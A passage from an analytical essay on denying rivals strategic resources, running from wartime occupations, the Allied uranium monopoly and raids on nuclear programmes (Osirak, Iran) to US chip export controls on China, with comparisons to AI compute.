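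India has kept Pakistan off the glacier for more than 40 years but has gained almost nothing else from it. Some Indian strategists value the ridge because it separates Pakistani-held territory from land that China controls. But India probably would not have kept a permanent garrison there without the Pakistani plan in 1983.

### Why only Iceland was quiet

| | Norway | Iceland | Southern Indochina | Siachen |
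|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What the occupier took** | Ore route and bases | Base beside the Atlantic convoys | Bases close to Malaya and the Indies | Mountain passes |
| **Could it use this?** | Yes, but with a much smaller navy | Yes, while Britain held the sea | Yes, until the oil ran out | Only to block Pakistan |
| **Did the rival have a substitute?** | Partly: Britain could still blockade the North Sea | Yes: French ports | Yes: Singapore and the Philippines | Not on the ridge |
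| **What third parties did** | Sweden kept trading; Norwegian ships joined the Allies | The United States took over the garrison | The Dutch and British joined the freeze | Stayed out |
| **What the rival had already planned** | Landings at the same ports | Nothing firm | Tighter trade restrictions | Its own occupation |

Whether the rival could keep soldiers there supplied mattered more than which side was closer. Iceland is only slightly closer to Scotland than to Norway, where Germany had ports and airfields by the summer of 1940. In southern Norway, German aircraft made up for a weaker navy. At Narvik, near the limit of the aircraft's range, the German landing almost failed, and Iceland was even further away.

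Pakistan can supply its posts more easily than India can because they are lower and closer to its own roads. Holding the top of the ridge makes India's positions very hard to capture, but it doesn't make it hard for Pakistan to stay nearby and keep trying. A state that occupies a place first can therefore still face an opponent there for decades.

A rival's need for a place is a poor guide to whether it will fight there. Neither India nor Pakistan needed the glacier, yet they fought over it for 19 years. Need mattered much more in 1941, but what the powers needed lay outside Indochina. Britain and the United States feared for Malaya and the Indies, so they cut off Japan's money and oil without trying to push it out of Indochina. Japan could not do without the oil, so it attacked them to secure another supply. Occupying Iceland did not deprive Germany of anything it already relied on.

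Germany also had other priorities when the Americans arrived in Iceland. It had submarines that could have attacked their ships, but it had just invaded the Soviet Union. If Roosevelt had sent the marines a year later, when Germany was already at war with the United States, Germany would have responded differently. When a rival doesn't contest an occupation, it may only be because it is busy elsewhere.

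These cases probably make occupying first look more successful than it is, because in each the occupier got there and stayed. They also aren't independent. Britain occupied Iceland because Germany had taken Denmark, and Germany was less able to follow partly because it had lost ships off Norway.

For a captured chip factory, Indochina is the most worrying precedent. Japan relied on American oil, and a state that seized a fab would probably rely on Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals. Britain did not need German goods to hold Iceland, and India did not need Pakistani goods to hold the ridge. The state might expect the Dutch and Japanese governments to impose only limited restrictions, as Japan expected of the United States. But once officials can refuse licences, a partial cut-off can become a complete one without any leader clearly deciding on it.

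## Uranium monopoly and attacks on nuclear programmes

The attempt by the United States and Britain to buy up the world's uranium is a fairly direct test of whether a state can stop a rival by controlling something the rival needs. They had been trying for more than a year when the Soviet Union was short of uranium. Japan had gone to war for another supply of oil a few years earlier, after the United States cut it off, but the Soviet Union could mine the uranium it needed at home and in countries its army already occupied.

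### Buying the world's uranium

In June 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill created the Combined Development Trust to acquire uranium and thorium, the raw materials of atomic energy. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, chaired it. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014), Groves wanted to control the world market as well as supply his own project. The richest ore came from the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo, and in September 1944 the Belgian government in exile gave the United States and Britain first claim on the ore the Congo produced. The owner consented to the purchase, but it had much the same purpose as a pre-emptive seizure.

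In a secret letter of 3 December, *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, Groves (1945) estimated that the Trust's countries had a very strong position in existing uranium mines but a much weaker one in unmined ore.

| Source of uranium | Trust's share | Who had the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Output of countries already producing | 97% | Not stated |
| Large, lower-grade deposits that could soon be commercial | 60%, in South Africa | Sweden |
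| Large, low-grade deposits usable after ten years or more if cost didn't matter | 35%, in the United States and India | The Soviet Union and Argentina |

Groves thought that Soviet ore was far inferior and that the Soviet Union could probably use it only if it completely disregarded the cost. He also warned that the Trust could never control all the world's uranium.

A bomb programme needs a certain quantity of uranium, not a certain share of the world's supply, so a 97% monopoly could still leave a rival with enough. Groves took 100 tons of uranium and thorium as the smallest practical working stock. If the world could produce 10,000 tons, a rival would need only 1% of it to get started. Like the firm that has to buy every substitute route into a market, the Trust had to buy every source of supply, and Groves knew that it couldn't.

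Historians often quote Groves as expecting the Soviet Union to need about 20 years to build a bomb, though his letter gives no estimate. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, had warned in September 1944 that a capable country could catch up in three or four years. As late as 1948, a year before the first Soviet test, Groves wrote in the *Saturday Evening Post*, in a passage the museum quotes, that the Soviet Union lacked the precision industry, skills and scientists to come close to repeating the Manhattan Project.

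### The ore in Germany

Germany captured more than 1,000 tons of Belgian uranium ore and compounds in 1940. The Alsos mission, an American team that followed the Allied armies through Europe, had to find out how close German scientists were to a bomb. By the end of 1944 it had learned that they were far from building one, so the main reason to seize the ore quickly was to keep it from the Soviet Union.

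In April 1945 an American and British team drove to Stassfurt, in the planned Soviet occupation zone, and took away about 1,100 tons of ore. A month earlier, more than 600 American bombers had wrecked a uranium-processing plant at Oranienburg, north of Berlin. Groves had asked for the raid, and later said he wanted to keep the plant out of Soviet hands.

Soviet scientists were searching too. In May a team that included the physicists Yuli Khariton and Isaak Kikoin found a little over 100 tons of uranium oxide at Neustadt-Glewe, in northern Germany, roughly the amount Groves considered the minimum working stock. Khariton later recalled Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, telling him the find had saved about a year.

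If 100 tons saved the Soviet Union a year, losing the much larger stock at Stassfurt may well have delayed its nuclear programme. But extra ore would quickly have become less useful. Once Kurchatov had enough for his first reactors, another few hundred tons would have sat unused until engineers built more reactors.

### Mining at any cost

The Soviet Union mined uranium regardless of cost, which was roughly what Groves had thought would make its ore usable. It opened mines in Central Asia, where much of the ore was poor and mules carried some of it down from the mountains. On 23 November 1945, ten days before Groves wrote his letter, Czechoslovakia secretly agreed to supply the Soviet Union with uranium from Jáchymov, where prisoners later did much of the mining. In eastern Germany, a Soviet-run company called Wismut sent large numbers of conscripted workers into the mines, and thousands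 of its miners developed lung cancer.

According to figures published after the Cold War, Soviet mines produced only about 15 tonnes of uranium in 1945 and about 280 tonnes in 1949. By then East Germany was supplying about 770 tonnes a year and Czechoslovakia about 150. More than three-quarters of that year's uranium came from outside the Soviet Union, mostly from land that the Red Army had taken for other reasons. Groves had considered what the Soviet Union owned in 1945 but not what it could get from the countries it dominated, and his letter mentions neither Czechoslovakia nor Germany.

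Nobody has established how much time the shortage cost. The American and Soviet timetables suggest a limit.

| | United States | Soviet Union | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First working reactor | December 1942 | December 1946 | 4 years |
| First bomb test | July 1945 | August 1949 | 4 years 1 month |

The United States and the Soviet Union each took a little over two and a half years to get from a first reactor to a bomb. If a lack of ore slowed the Soviet programme, it probably did so mostly before December 1946, while Kurchatov was still collecting uranium for his first reactor. Stalin had ordered a full-scale programme only in August 1945, so the shortage could hardly have delayed the bomb by much more than a year. The comparison is rough because the Soviet Union had stolen American designs but was also rebuilding after a ruinous war.

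The Trust doesn't seem to have provoked the Soviet programme either. Stalin had approved a small project during the war, and he expanded it after the United States destroyed Hiroshima, which gave him a much stronger reason to build a bomb than the American contract with a Belgian mining company did.

### The raid on Osirak

Bombing a reactor denies a rival nuclear material faster than buying up ore does. On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s took less than two minutes to destroy Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet begun operating. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary during the 1991 Gulf War, thanked the Israeli pilots for making his job easier, and many others have credited them with preventing an Iraqi bomb.

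Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, doubts that the attack on Osirak prevented much. France had refused to sell Iraq a type of reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight bombs a year. Osirak was a research reactor that produced plutonium inefficiently. Estimates of how much it could make varied widely, and even a sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kilograms.

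| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists | 2 kg | 2½ years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7 to 8 months |

The US Congressional Research Service was the most sceptical, and thought one warhead's worth would most likely take 10 to 30 years.

All these estimates assume that Iraq could have made plutonium without anyone stopping it. Reiter argues that French technicians, who were always on site, would have noticed. To make enough plutonium for one weapon, Iraq would have had to move highly radioactive rods about 1,200 separate times. It would also have used much more fuel than normal research required, and France could have cut off the supply. Critics at the time replied that Iraq could keep inspectors out, as it had for several months in 1980. Some French technicians stayed during that episode,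 though, and inspectors later accounted for all the fuel.

Iraq's intentions before the raid are harder to establish. Saddam Hussein had called the reactor purchase the first step towards an Arab atomic weapon, and Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear scientist, says Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb in December 1979. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which uses several newer Iraqi sources, concludes that Iraq had no covert weapons programme until the raid triggered one. Her Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, says Iraq meant to use Osirak to gain knowledge it would need if it later acquired a more suitable reactor. On this account, Iraq wanted the option of building a weapon but had not decided to build one until the raid prompted it to.

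Saddam's behaviour after the raid supports her. In September 1981 he brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, whom he had imprisoned in 1979, and told him that Iraq needed something to deter Israel. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm the damage at Osirak, and built its new programme in secret. According to Reiter, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion.

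These numbers probably come from Hamza, who gave the same ones on American television in 2003. David Albright, a former weapons inspector who once wrote an article with Hamza, came to think Hamza exaggerated. The raid also can't be the cause of all 6,600 extra scientists. The growth took years, Iraq was fighting Iran for most of that time, and it sped up the programme again after invading Kuwait in 1990.

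Even so, the figures illustrate how a larger effort can outweigh a harder method. Losing the reactor pushed Iraq towards enriching uranium, which took more work than making plutonium. If staff grew 17.5-fold, as the figures imply, and output grew in proportion, the raid would have delayed a bomb only if enrichment took more than 17.5 times as much work as making plutonium. In practice, output would have grown much less than staff, since people take time to train and Braut-Hegghammer describes the programme as grossly inefficient.

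### Why Iraq had no bomb in 1991

Defenders of the raid can point out that Iraq still had no nuclear weapon when the Gulf War began, almost ten years later. Jeremy Tamsett, whom Reiter considers the most persuasive of them, argues that Iraq ran into problems with enrichment that it couldn't solve, and that it might otherwise have used the money to build secret plutonium reactors.

Reiter replies that Tamsett's estimate for Osirak, 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, is far too high. Iraq began planning a secret reactor in 1985, but probably only because it had lost Osirak, and the project never got beyond theoretical studies. Iraq's weapon design was also unfinished in 1991. Its scientists still had to work out how to shape the explosives and make the bomb small enough to deliver, which they would have had to do with plutonium too.

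By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge, the equipment to make more, and plans for a thousand. Albright estimates that Iraq could have had enough enriched uranium for two bombs by 1995 and, by 1997, could have been producing enough for three more each year. The coalition's victory and the inspections that followed prevented this. If Saddam had not invaded Kuwait, the raid would probably look like a serious mistake.

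Reiter thinks the raid did little to slow Iraq, because inspectors would have stopped the plutonium route anyway, while Braut-Hegghammer thinks it forced Iraq onto a slower route. But both conclude that the raid made Saddam more determined, and the evidence for this is better than the evidence for a long delay.

A raid might work better against a less developed programme. Braut-Hegghammer suggests that a state with only a few facilities may give up after losing one, because rebuilding is too expensive and foreign suppliers may refuse to help. A state that can already produce its own nuclear fuel can rebuild faster and has more officials with an interest in doing so. She puts Iran in the second group and warned in 2011 that an attack could speed up its pursuit of a bomb.

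Syria may be an example of a state that gave up. In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that North Korea was helping Syria build at al-Kibar. Syria bulldozed the ruins, and no replacement reactor is known. The civil war that began in 2011 would have made building one very difficult, so it's unclear how much of this was due to the raid.

### Which programmes states attack

Most nuclear programmes are never attacked, so a few famous raids can be misleading about the risk. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. Serious consideration includes, for example, a leader authorising a strike that never happened or asking another government to help with one. They then tested statistically which conditions made attacks,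 or serious consideration of them, more likely.

They found that states were more likely to target a programme if they had previously fought its owner, if the owner was highly autocratic, or if the two countries' foreign policy interests differed widely. The prospect of retaliation did not deter attacks, and fear of international condemnation seemed to make no difference.

In individual cases, however, leaders have decided against attacking nuclear facilities because they feared the consequences. Fuhrmann reports in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that the United States chose not to bomb Chinese and North Korean facilities partly because of the military consequences. India called off a strike on Pakistan's Kahuta enrichment plant in the 1980s, partly because officials feared that other countries would condemn it. In 2007 George W. Bush refused an Israeli request to bomb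 the Syrian reactor because he feared a severe reaction.

Part of the disagreement may come from counting plans together with attacks. Threats of retaliation could stop a government from carrying out a plan without stopping it from making one. If plans count, India's plan is evidence that states are willing to strike, even though India didn't carry it out.

Fuhrmann also notes that Iraq and Syria each had one main facility when Israel attacked them, while Iran had at least half a dozen. The Allies also had a single main target in the Second World War, a heavy-water plant in Norway that they believed Germany's bomb project couldn't do without. They needed several attacks over two years, including a bombing in November 1943 that set production back by a few months. In 1944 saboteurs sank a ferry carrying heavy water to Germany. Even this success is hard to interpret, since Germany wasn't close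 to a bomb.

### Iran's missing uranium

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined later that month. The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had estimated that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, fairly close to the 90% typical of weapons. According to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026), that estimate dates from the day the attack began, and the agency can't establish the stockpile's present size, composition or location.

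A second war began on 28 February 2026. In its first week, the United States and Israel concentrated on Iran's navy and missile industry. Talcott (2026), in *Trump’s Iran options include special operations raid on nuclear sites*, reported that they had largely spared the tunnels at Isfahan, which were believed to hold enough uranium for up to ten bombs. American and Israeli planners had an option to send special forces to seize and destroy nuclear sites. Iran had already begun covering tunnel entrances with soil.

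American forces later drew up a ground mission to capture the uranium, according to Ynet's *US prepared urgent ground mission to seize Iran’s uranium* (2026). President Trump stopped it because he feared Iranian retaliation, heavy American casualties and damage to the world economy. Israel National News' *Trump paused 'extreme risk' commando raid inside Iran* (2026) attributes the story to CNN. By late July, the United States was again considering a mission. Ynet's *US mulls sending special forces into Iran* (2026) cited a New York Post report that it could need thousands of troops, including bomb-disposal teams and soldiers to secure escape routes. No attempt had become public by the end of November.

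Capturing the uranium would let the captor weigh it, a big advantage over bombing, which can bury the containers without showing how many were there. But the Alsos mission's success at Stassfurt is a poor guide to how hard a capture would be, because Germany was collapsing and Allied troops already held the area. At Isfahan, American soldiers would have to dig in the middle of a hostile country for material that might no longer be there.

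Diplomacy has removed more uranium from Iran than force has. In December 2015, under its nuclear agreement with the United States and five other powers, Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia. The United States left that agreement in 2018, and Iran later began enriching uranium to 60%.

### What inspectors can still establish

Inspectors visited Iran's Bushehr power plant in September but no other Iranian nuclear facility, according to *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (AFP, in Arab News, November 2026). The UN nuclear agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted material to other uses.

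The bombing of Iran in June 2025 prevented the IAEA's first inspection of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran told the agency about the plant on 12 June, and inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the bombing began. Fakti's *IAEA warns about Iran* reports that the agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains any nuclear material, questions the inspection would have answered.

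The United States doesn't seem sure either. Trump has repeatedly claimed to have obliterated Iran's nuclear capabilities, but Scripps News' *US offers millions for information on Iran’s nuclear program despite Trump’s claims* (2026) reported in November that Washington was offering up to $20 million for information about the programme.

Small remainders of uranium matter here for the same reason they did in 1945. By the IAEA's usual measure, about 42 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% is enough for one bomb if enriched further. If strikes had destroyed or permanently buried 90% of the stockpile, the remaining 44 kilograms would still be enough. Iran would need working centrifuges to enrich it and a plant to turn it into metal, so damage to those facilities probably matters more than the percentage of uranium destroyed. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear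 program remains a threat* (2026) describes badly damaged sites but possibly enough uranium for ten bombs.

Even severe damage is not evidence of what Iran's leaders want. Iran has long denied seeking a bomb, and no public evidence shows that it has decided to build one. Asharq Al-Awsat's *معهد أميركي يرصد منشأة إيرانية محصنة تحت الأرض قيد البناء السريع* (2026) ("American institute spots fortified Iranian underground facility under rapid construction") quotes a deputy foreign minister as saying that inspectors would get no access until Iran's conditions were met and the war had permanently ended. A government hiding a weapons programme would refuse inspections, but so might one that wanted something to bargain with or feared that inspectors' findings would help attackers plan the next air strike.

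The new construction is similarly ambiguous. *Iran said racing to build underground facility between key nuclear sites* (The Times of Israel, late November 2026) reported that satellite images showed a large site built unusually fast inside a mountain. Work there began in December 2025, about six months after the first strikes. The site might be for missiles, but the Institute for Science and International Security, which published the images, couldn't determine its purpose or rule out a nuclear one.

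*Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (The Times of Israel, 2026) reported that Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear programme, said Iran had built its underground nuclear sites because of American and Israeli threats. This explanation is convenient for him, and Iran had been digging long before 2025. Its underground enrichment plant at Fordow became public in 2009. But Iraq also hid its programme after the attack on Osirak. Formal models of preventive war suggest that hiding a programme is dangerous because a rival that can't see it may attack on suspicion alone.

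The strikes have therefore damaged Iran's ability to make a bomb and made that ability much harder to measure. It is not yet known whether they have also strengthened Iran's desire for a bomb, and it may not be known for years. Historians needed about three decades and new Iraqi sources to reach a reasonably clear view of Osirak.

### Ore, chips and copied software

Uranium keeps almost indefinitely, so each ton the Trust bought stayed out of Soviet hands for good. But a state that tried to corner the market in chips would have to do so again with every new generation, because chips quickly become obsolete.

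Older or weaker chips are roughly equivalent to poor ore. A rival willing to pay can use more of them, along with more electricity and engineering, but money can only partly replace good equipment. The Soviet Union could make prisoners mine uranium. Extra labour cannot, however, produce a machine that only one company in the world knows how to build. Chipmaking machines are therefore probably a better chokepoint than uranium mines were, at least until a rival learns to make its own.

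AI differs from nuclear weapons even more because software can be copied. Soviet spies could steal the design of the American bomb, but Kurchatov still needed tons of uranium to build one. A thief who copies a trained AI model gets the finished product, and running it takes far fewer chips than training it did. Copies also protect against sabotage. Amazon's customers in the Gulf could move their software elsewhere, while Iraq had no comparable way to recover the Osirak reactor.

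How long denial can work also depends on what the rival wants. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb stays about the same from year to year, so even a slow programme eventually gets enough. In AI, by contrast, better methods steadily reduce the computing power needed for any given task, while the most advanced projects keep using more. Suppose a rival is left with half the chips that today's best system requires. If the requirement for a system of that quality falls by two-thirds in a year, the rival will be able to build one within that year. But if the leading projects triple their computing power over the same period, the rival will have only a sixth of what they use. Cutting off the rival's chips could therefore keep it behind the leader for a long time, but may delay it by only a year in gaining a particular dangerous capability, such as designing a biological weapon.

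## Chip export controls and the Dutch takeover of Nexperia

Only a few companies can make the best AI chips or the machines that print them, so the United States has had a better chance of controlling these than anyone had of monopolising uranium, whose ore turned up in too many places. Since October 2022 it has restricted which chips Chinese firms can buy, and in November 2026 it also restricted which they can rent. The Dutch government went further in September 2025 and took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker. China retaliated against both countries by withholding something else they needed. It is harder to tell whether the American controls also made China build more of its own chips, because it was trying to do that long before 2022.

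### Four years of American rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, issued its first broad rules on 7 October 2022. They cut Chinese buyers off from the most powerful AI chips and much of the equipment for making advanced chips. The rules covered a chip if it was both very powerful and very fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia therefore designed two chips for China, the A800 and H800, that kept nearly all the processing power but exchanged data more slowly. DeepSeek later trained the model behind R1 on about 2,000 H800s.

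BIS dropped the speed test in October 2023. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains that BIS began looking at performance density instead, roughly a chip's processing power for its size. BIS also extended license requirements to 43 countries to stop firms from sending chips to China through third countries. In December 2024, BIS added high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment to the controls. Its *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) states that the aim was to further impair China's ability to make advanced chips for weapons and AI.

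Other decisions loosened the controls. In May 2025 BIS said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden administration scheme for licensing AI chips worldwide, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). On 30 September 2025 BIS extended its trade blacklist, the Entity List, to subsidiaries at least half owned by listed firms. Six weeks later it suspended that change until 9 November 2026, as the Federal Register (2025) records. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then eased the review of some chip exports to China. Under one condition in the Federal Register, a company can ship China no more than half as much of a product as it ships to American customers.

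China has therefore never faced a complete cut-off, and the evidence from these years shows only what a partial and changeable one does.

### The rule of 16 November 2026

A Chinese firm that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could still rent time on them in Malaysia or Indonesia. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had once advised that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity as a service. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that rented foreign data centres supplied 24% of China's AI computing power and smuggled Nvidia chips another 22%, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips*.

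Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States if it knows that the centre gives, or will give, Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is how many trillion operations it can perform each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An Nvidia H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s or five racks of the newer GB200 would exceed the limit.

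Data centres that share their work count as one. A Chinese firm could still rent a few hundred chips from each of several unconnected centres. That might be enough to run a finished model for many customers, but it would be a poor way to train a large one, because training requires the chips to exchange data constantly.

The supplier also has to find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the data centre won't disclose this, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about the Chinese customers unless the supplier can resolve the doubt. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that a data centre needs authorisation if it starts renting to Chinese firms above the limit after the chips arrive.

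To curb smuggling, the rule also requires suppliers to get licences before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient has an American parent company and the supplier files monthly reports. Under the same rule, Chinese chip designers will generally need approval before foundries such as TSMC can make advanced chips for them.

The rule took effect on 19 November. Data centres already renting to Chinese firms above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

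The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale points out that BIS had urged Congress to pass a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. BIS now says that its 2023 rules already banned some of this renting. The rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, though American cloud companies seem unlikely to risk serving Chinese AI developers. Nvidia's distributors have gone further than the rule requires. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that they have told customers they won't sell to anyone who rents any computing power to Chinese firms.

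Southeast Asian countries will lose business, but they haven't resisted. Shares in two Malaysian companies exposed to data centre construction fell nearly 20% the day after the announcement, according to IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation*. Singapore asked Washington how it would apply the rule and said it would not tolerate firms using the country to evade foreign export restrictions.

On 17 November, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures "if the US persists", according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. The next day, Xi Jinping greeted Donald Trump at Shenzhen airport with a hug. On 24 November, China extended its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The suspension now runs until 27 January 2027. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical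 minerals* (2026) notes that exporters still need licences and can't sell to the American military.

Beijing seems to be keeping the threat of a minerals ban in reserve. The wider trade truce ends on 10 January, so the short extension lets China bring it back soon if talks fail. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* quotes economist Alicia Garcia Herrero calling Trump "Xi's best option" for stopping further controls.

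### Signs of delay

Chinese developers say the controls slow them down. In 2024 Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer that money had never been his company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. After the November rule, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said, "It sets everyone back in China." The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* also reports that the developer Moonshot AI warned that losing foreign computing power could stretch the time between its major models from six months to more than a year. Moonshot has given up a $150 million lease in Indonesia.

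Another developer, Z.ai, is behind schedule with its next large model, GLM-5.5. The model was due in November, but the rule took effect only on 19 November, with a grace period for existing services. Unless its suppliers cut it off early, Z.ai was probably running late anyway, and companies with late products have a reason to blame Washington.

The loss for China as a whole would be moderate. If it lost all its rented computing power, 24% of the total, and the rest kept growing at the worldwide rate of 3.3 times a year, it would regain its earlier total in a little under three months. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) cites a forecast that renting would have supplied nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027. Losing a third would set China back about four months at that growth rate, or seven if its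 computing power only doubled each year. A developer that does most of its training abroad would lose a much larger share of its computing power than the country as a whole.

China can't easily make up the difference at home, because Huawei's output of AI compute is still tiny next to Nvidia's. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2025 that about 40% of Huawei's latest AI chips came out usable, up from 20% a year earlier. Most of the chips were still unusable, but Huawei had doubled the number of good ones it got from each silicon wafer without adding new machines.

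China's manufacturers can't buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, so they print the finest patterns with older equipment in several passes. Each extra pass takes time and can spoil the chip. In Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, the Chinese industry analyst Xiang Ligang says the most advanced lithography machines remain a bottleneck. Global Times is a state-run newspaper, so it has little reason to exaggerate this weakness. The article also reports that SMIC's monthly capacity rose about 10% in the year to September 2026, to 1.12 million wafers in eight-inch equivalents. Most of that capacity is for older kinds of chip, so the increase is weak evidence about China's ability to make AI chips.

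In 2019, however, the Dutch government had already stopped ASML from sending an extreme ultraviolet machine to China, under American pressure, so the 2022 rules did not cause the lithography gap.

### Signs of provocation

People who think the controls backfired often cite Nvidia's falling share of the Chinese market. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, said in May 2025 that the share had dropped from 95% to 50% in four years, and in October that it was zero. Huang was campaigning against the controls at the time. But Nvidia's revenue from China, including Hong Kong, rose from $5.8 billion in the year to January 2023 to $17.1 billion in the year to January 2025. In the first two years of controls, Nvidia's Chinese competitors grew while its own sales in China nearly tripled.

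Both governments contributed to the collapse of Nvidia's sales in China later in 2025. In April the United States began requiring a licence for the H20, another weaker chip designed for China. After Washington relented that summer, Beijing discouraged companies from buying it. In November it told new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, according to The Straits Times' *How China has expanded its economic toolkit during its trade truce* (2026). The following month it required chipmakers to use at least 50% Chinese equipment when they added capacity. China turned down foreign chips it could have bought, which shows that it has decided to build its own industry, whatever first prompted that decision.

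The November 2026 rule is shifting more spending to Chinese chipmakers. Tencent, which had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027, may move up to half its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers. Alibaba and ByteDance are making similar changes. SMIC's shares rose as much as 9% the day after the announcement, while those of Chinese AI developers fell.

But Chinese chip factories already can't meet demand, so at first the extra money will mostly raise prices. If the factories can make 100 chips and buyers' budgets grow by 50%, the buyers still get 100 chips and pay 50% more for each. The chipmakers can spend their higher profits on new factories, which take years to build. So the same rule can slow China's AI developers in 2027 and help its chipmakers in 2030.

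A Chinese substitute for ASML's machines would do the most to weaken the export controls. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had finished a prototype early that year that could produce extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Reuters described the prototype as the result of a six-year effort, so the project can't have been a response to the 2022 rules, but it may well have been one to the Dutch refusal in 2019.

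### What China was already doing

China set up a national chip investment fund of about 139 billion yuan in 2014, a second of 204 billion in 2019 and a third of 344 billion in 2024. The second fund was 47% larger than the first. If the third had been larger than the second by the same percentage, it would have been about 300 billion yuan. On this rough trend, export controls would account for only about 44 billion yuan of the third fund, or 13%.

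Spending on chipmaking equipment in China did not accelerate either. According to SEMI, the industry's trade association, spending rose from $13.1 billion in 2018 to $29.6 billion in 2021 and $49.6 billion in 2024. It grew 2.3-fold in the three years before the controls and 1.7-fold in the next three. These figures include foreign companies' factories in China, and in 2024 Chinese firms were probably stockpiling machines in case Washington banned more of them. But the figures may understate China's effort after 2022, because it was no longer allowed to buy some of the most expensive equipment.

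SMIC announced four large factory projects between July 2020 and August 2022, in Beijing, Shenzhen, Shanghai and Tianjin, at a total cost of about $26 billion. It announced all four before the October 2022 rules, so they should not be counted as responses to those rules.

American pressure on Chinese technology firms began before October 2022, though. Washington cut off the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE in 2018 and blacklisted Huawei in 2019 and SMIC in 2020, so China may have made some of its plans from those years in response. Only the plans of 2014 and 2015 clearly came before that pressure, and they were going badly. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan from 2015, came with a widely reported target of 70% self-sufficiency in chips by 2025. The research firm IC Insights estimated that factories in China, including foreign ones, supplied only about 17% of the country's chips in 2021.

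One reason was that Chinese companies preferred better foreign chips and machines when they could get them. The controls took that choice away. Beijing's ambition was already enormous, and the controls probably did less to increase it than to give private companies such as Tencent a reason to go along with it.

China has still ended up with less computing power than it could have bought. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, argues in *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem* that privileged access to chips is one important reason American companies lead in AI. The evidence so far supports him in that the controls have delayed China, but it doesn't show that the delay will last, which the argument for a permanent lead in compute requires. Whether it lasts depends heavily on whether the Shenzhen machine works.

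Miller also mentions analysts who saw an advantage in letting Chinese firms keep renting from foreign data centres. If the firms had come to depend on these data centres, the United States could have threatened to cut off their access later. Now that it has cut them off, it can't make that threat again unless it restores their access.

### Minerals and indium phosphide

China could respond much faster by restricting its own exports than by building chip factories. But not every Chinese restriction was a response to chip controls.

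| What China restricted | What the United States had just done |
|---|---|
| December 2024: banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | Widened its chip controls the day before |
| February 2025: required licences for indium phosphide | Put a new 10% tariff on Chinese goods |
| April 2025: required licences for seven rare earths | Announced tariffs on most of its trading partners |
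| October 2025: added five rare earths and rules for foreign producers | Extended its blacklist to subsidiaries |

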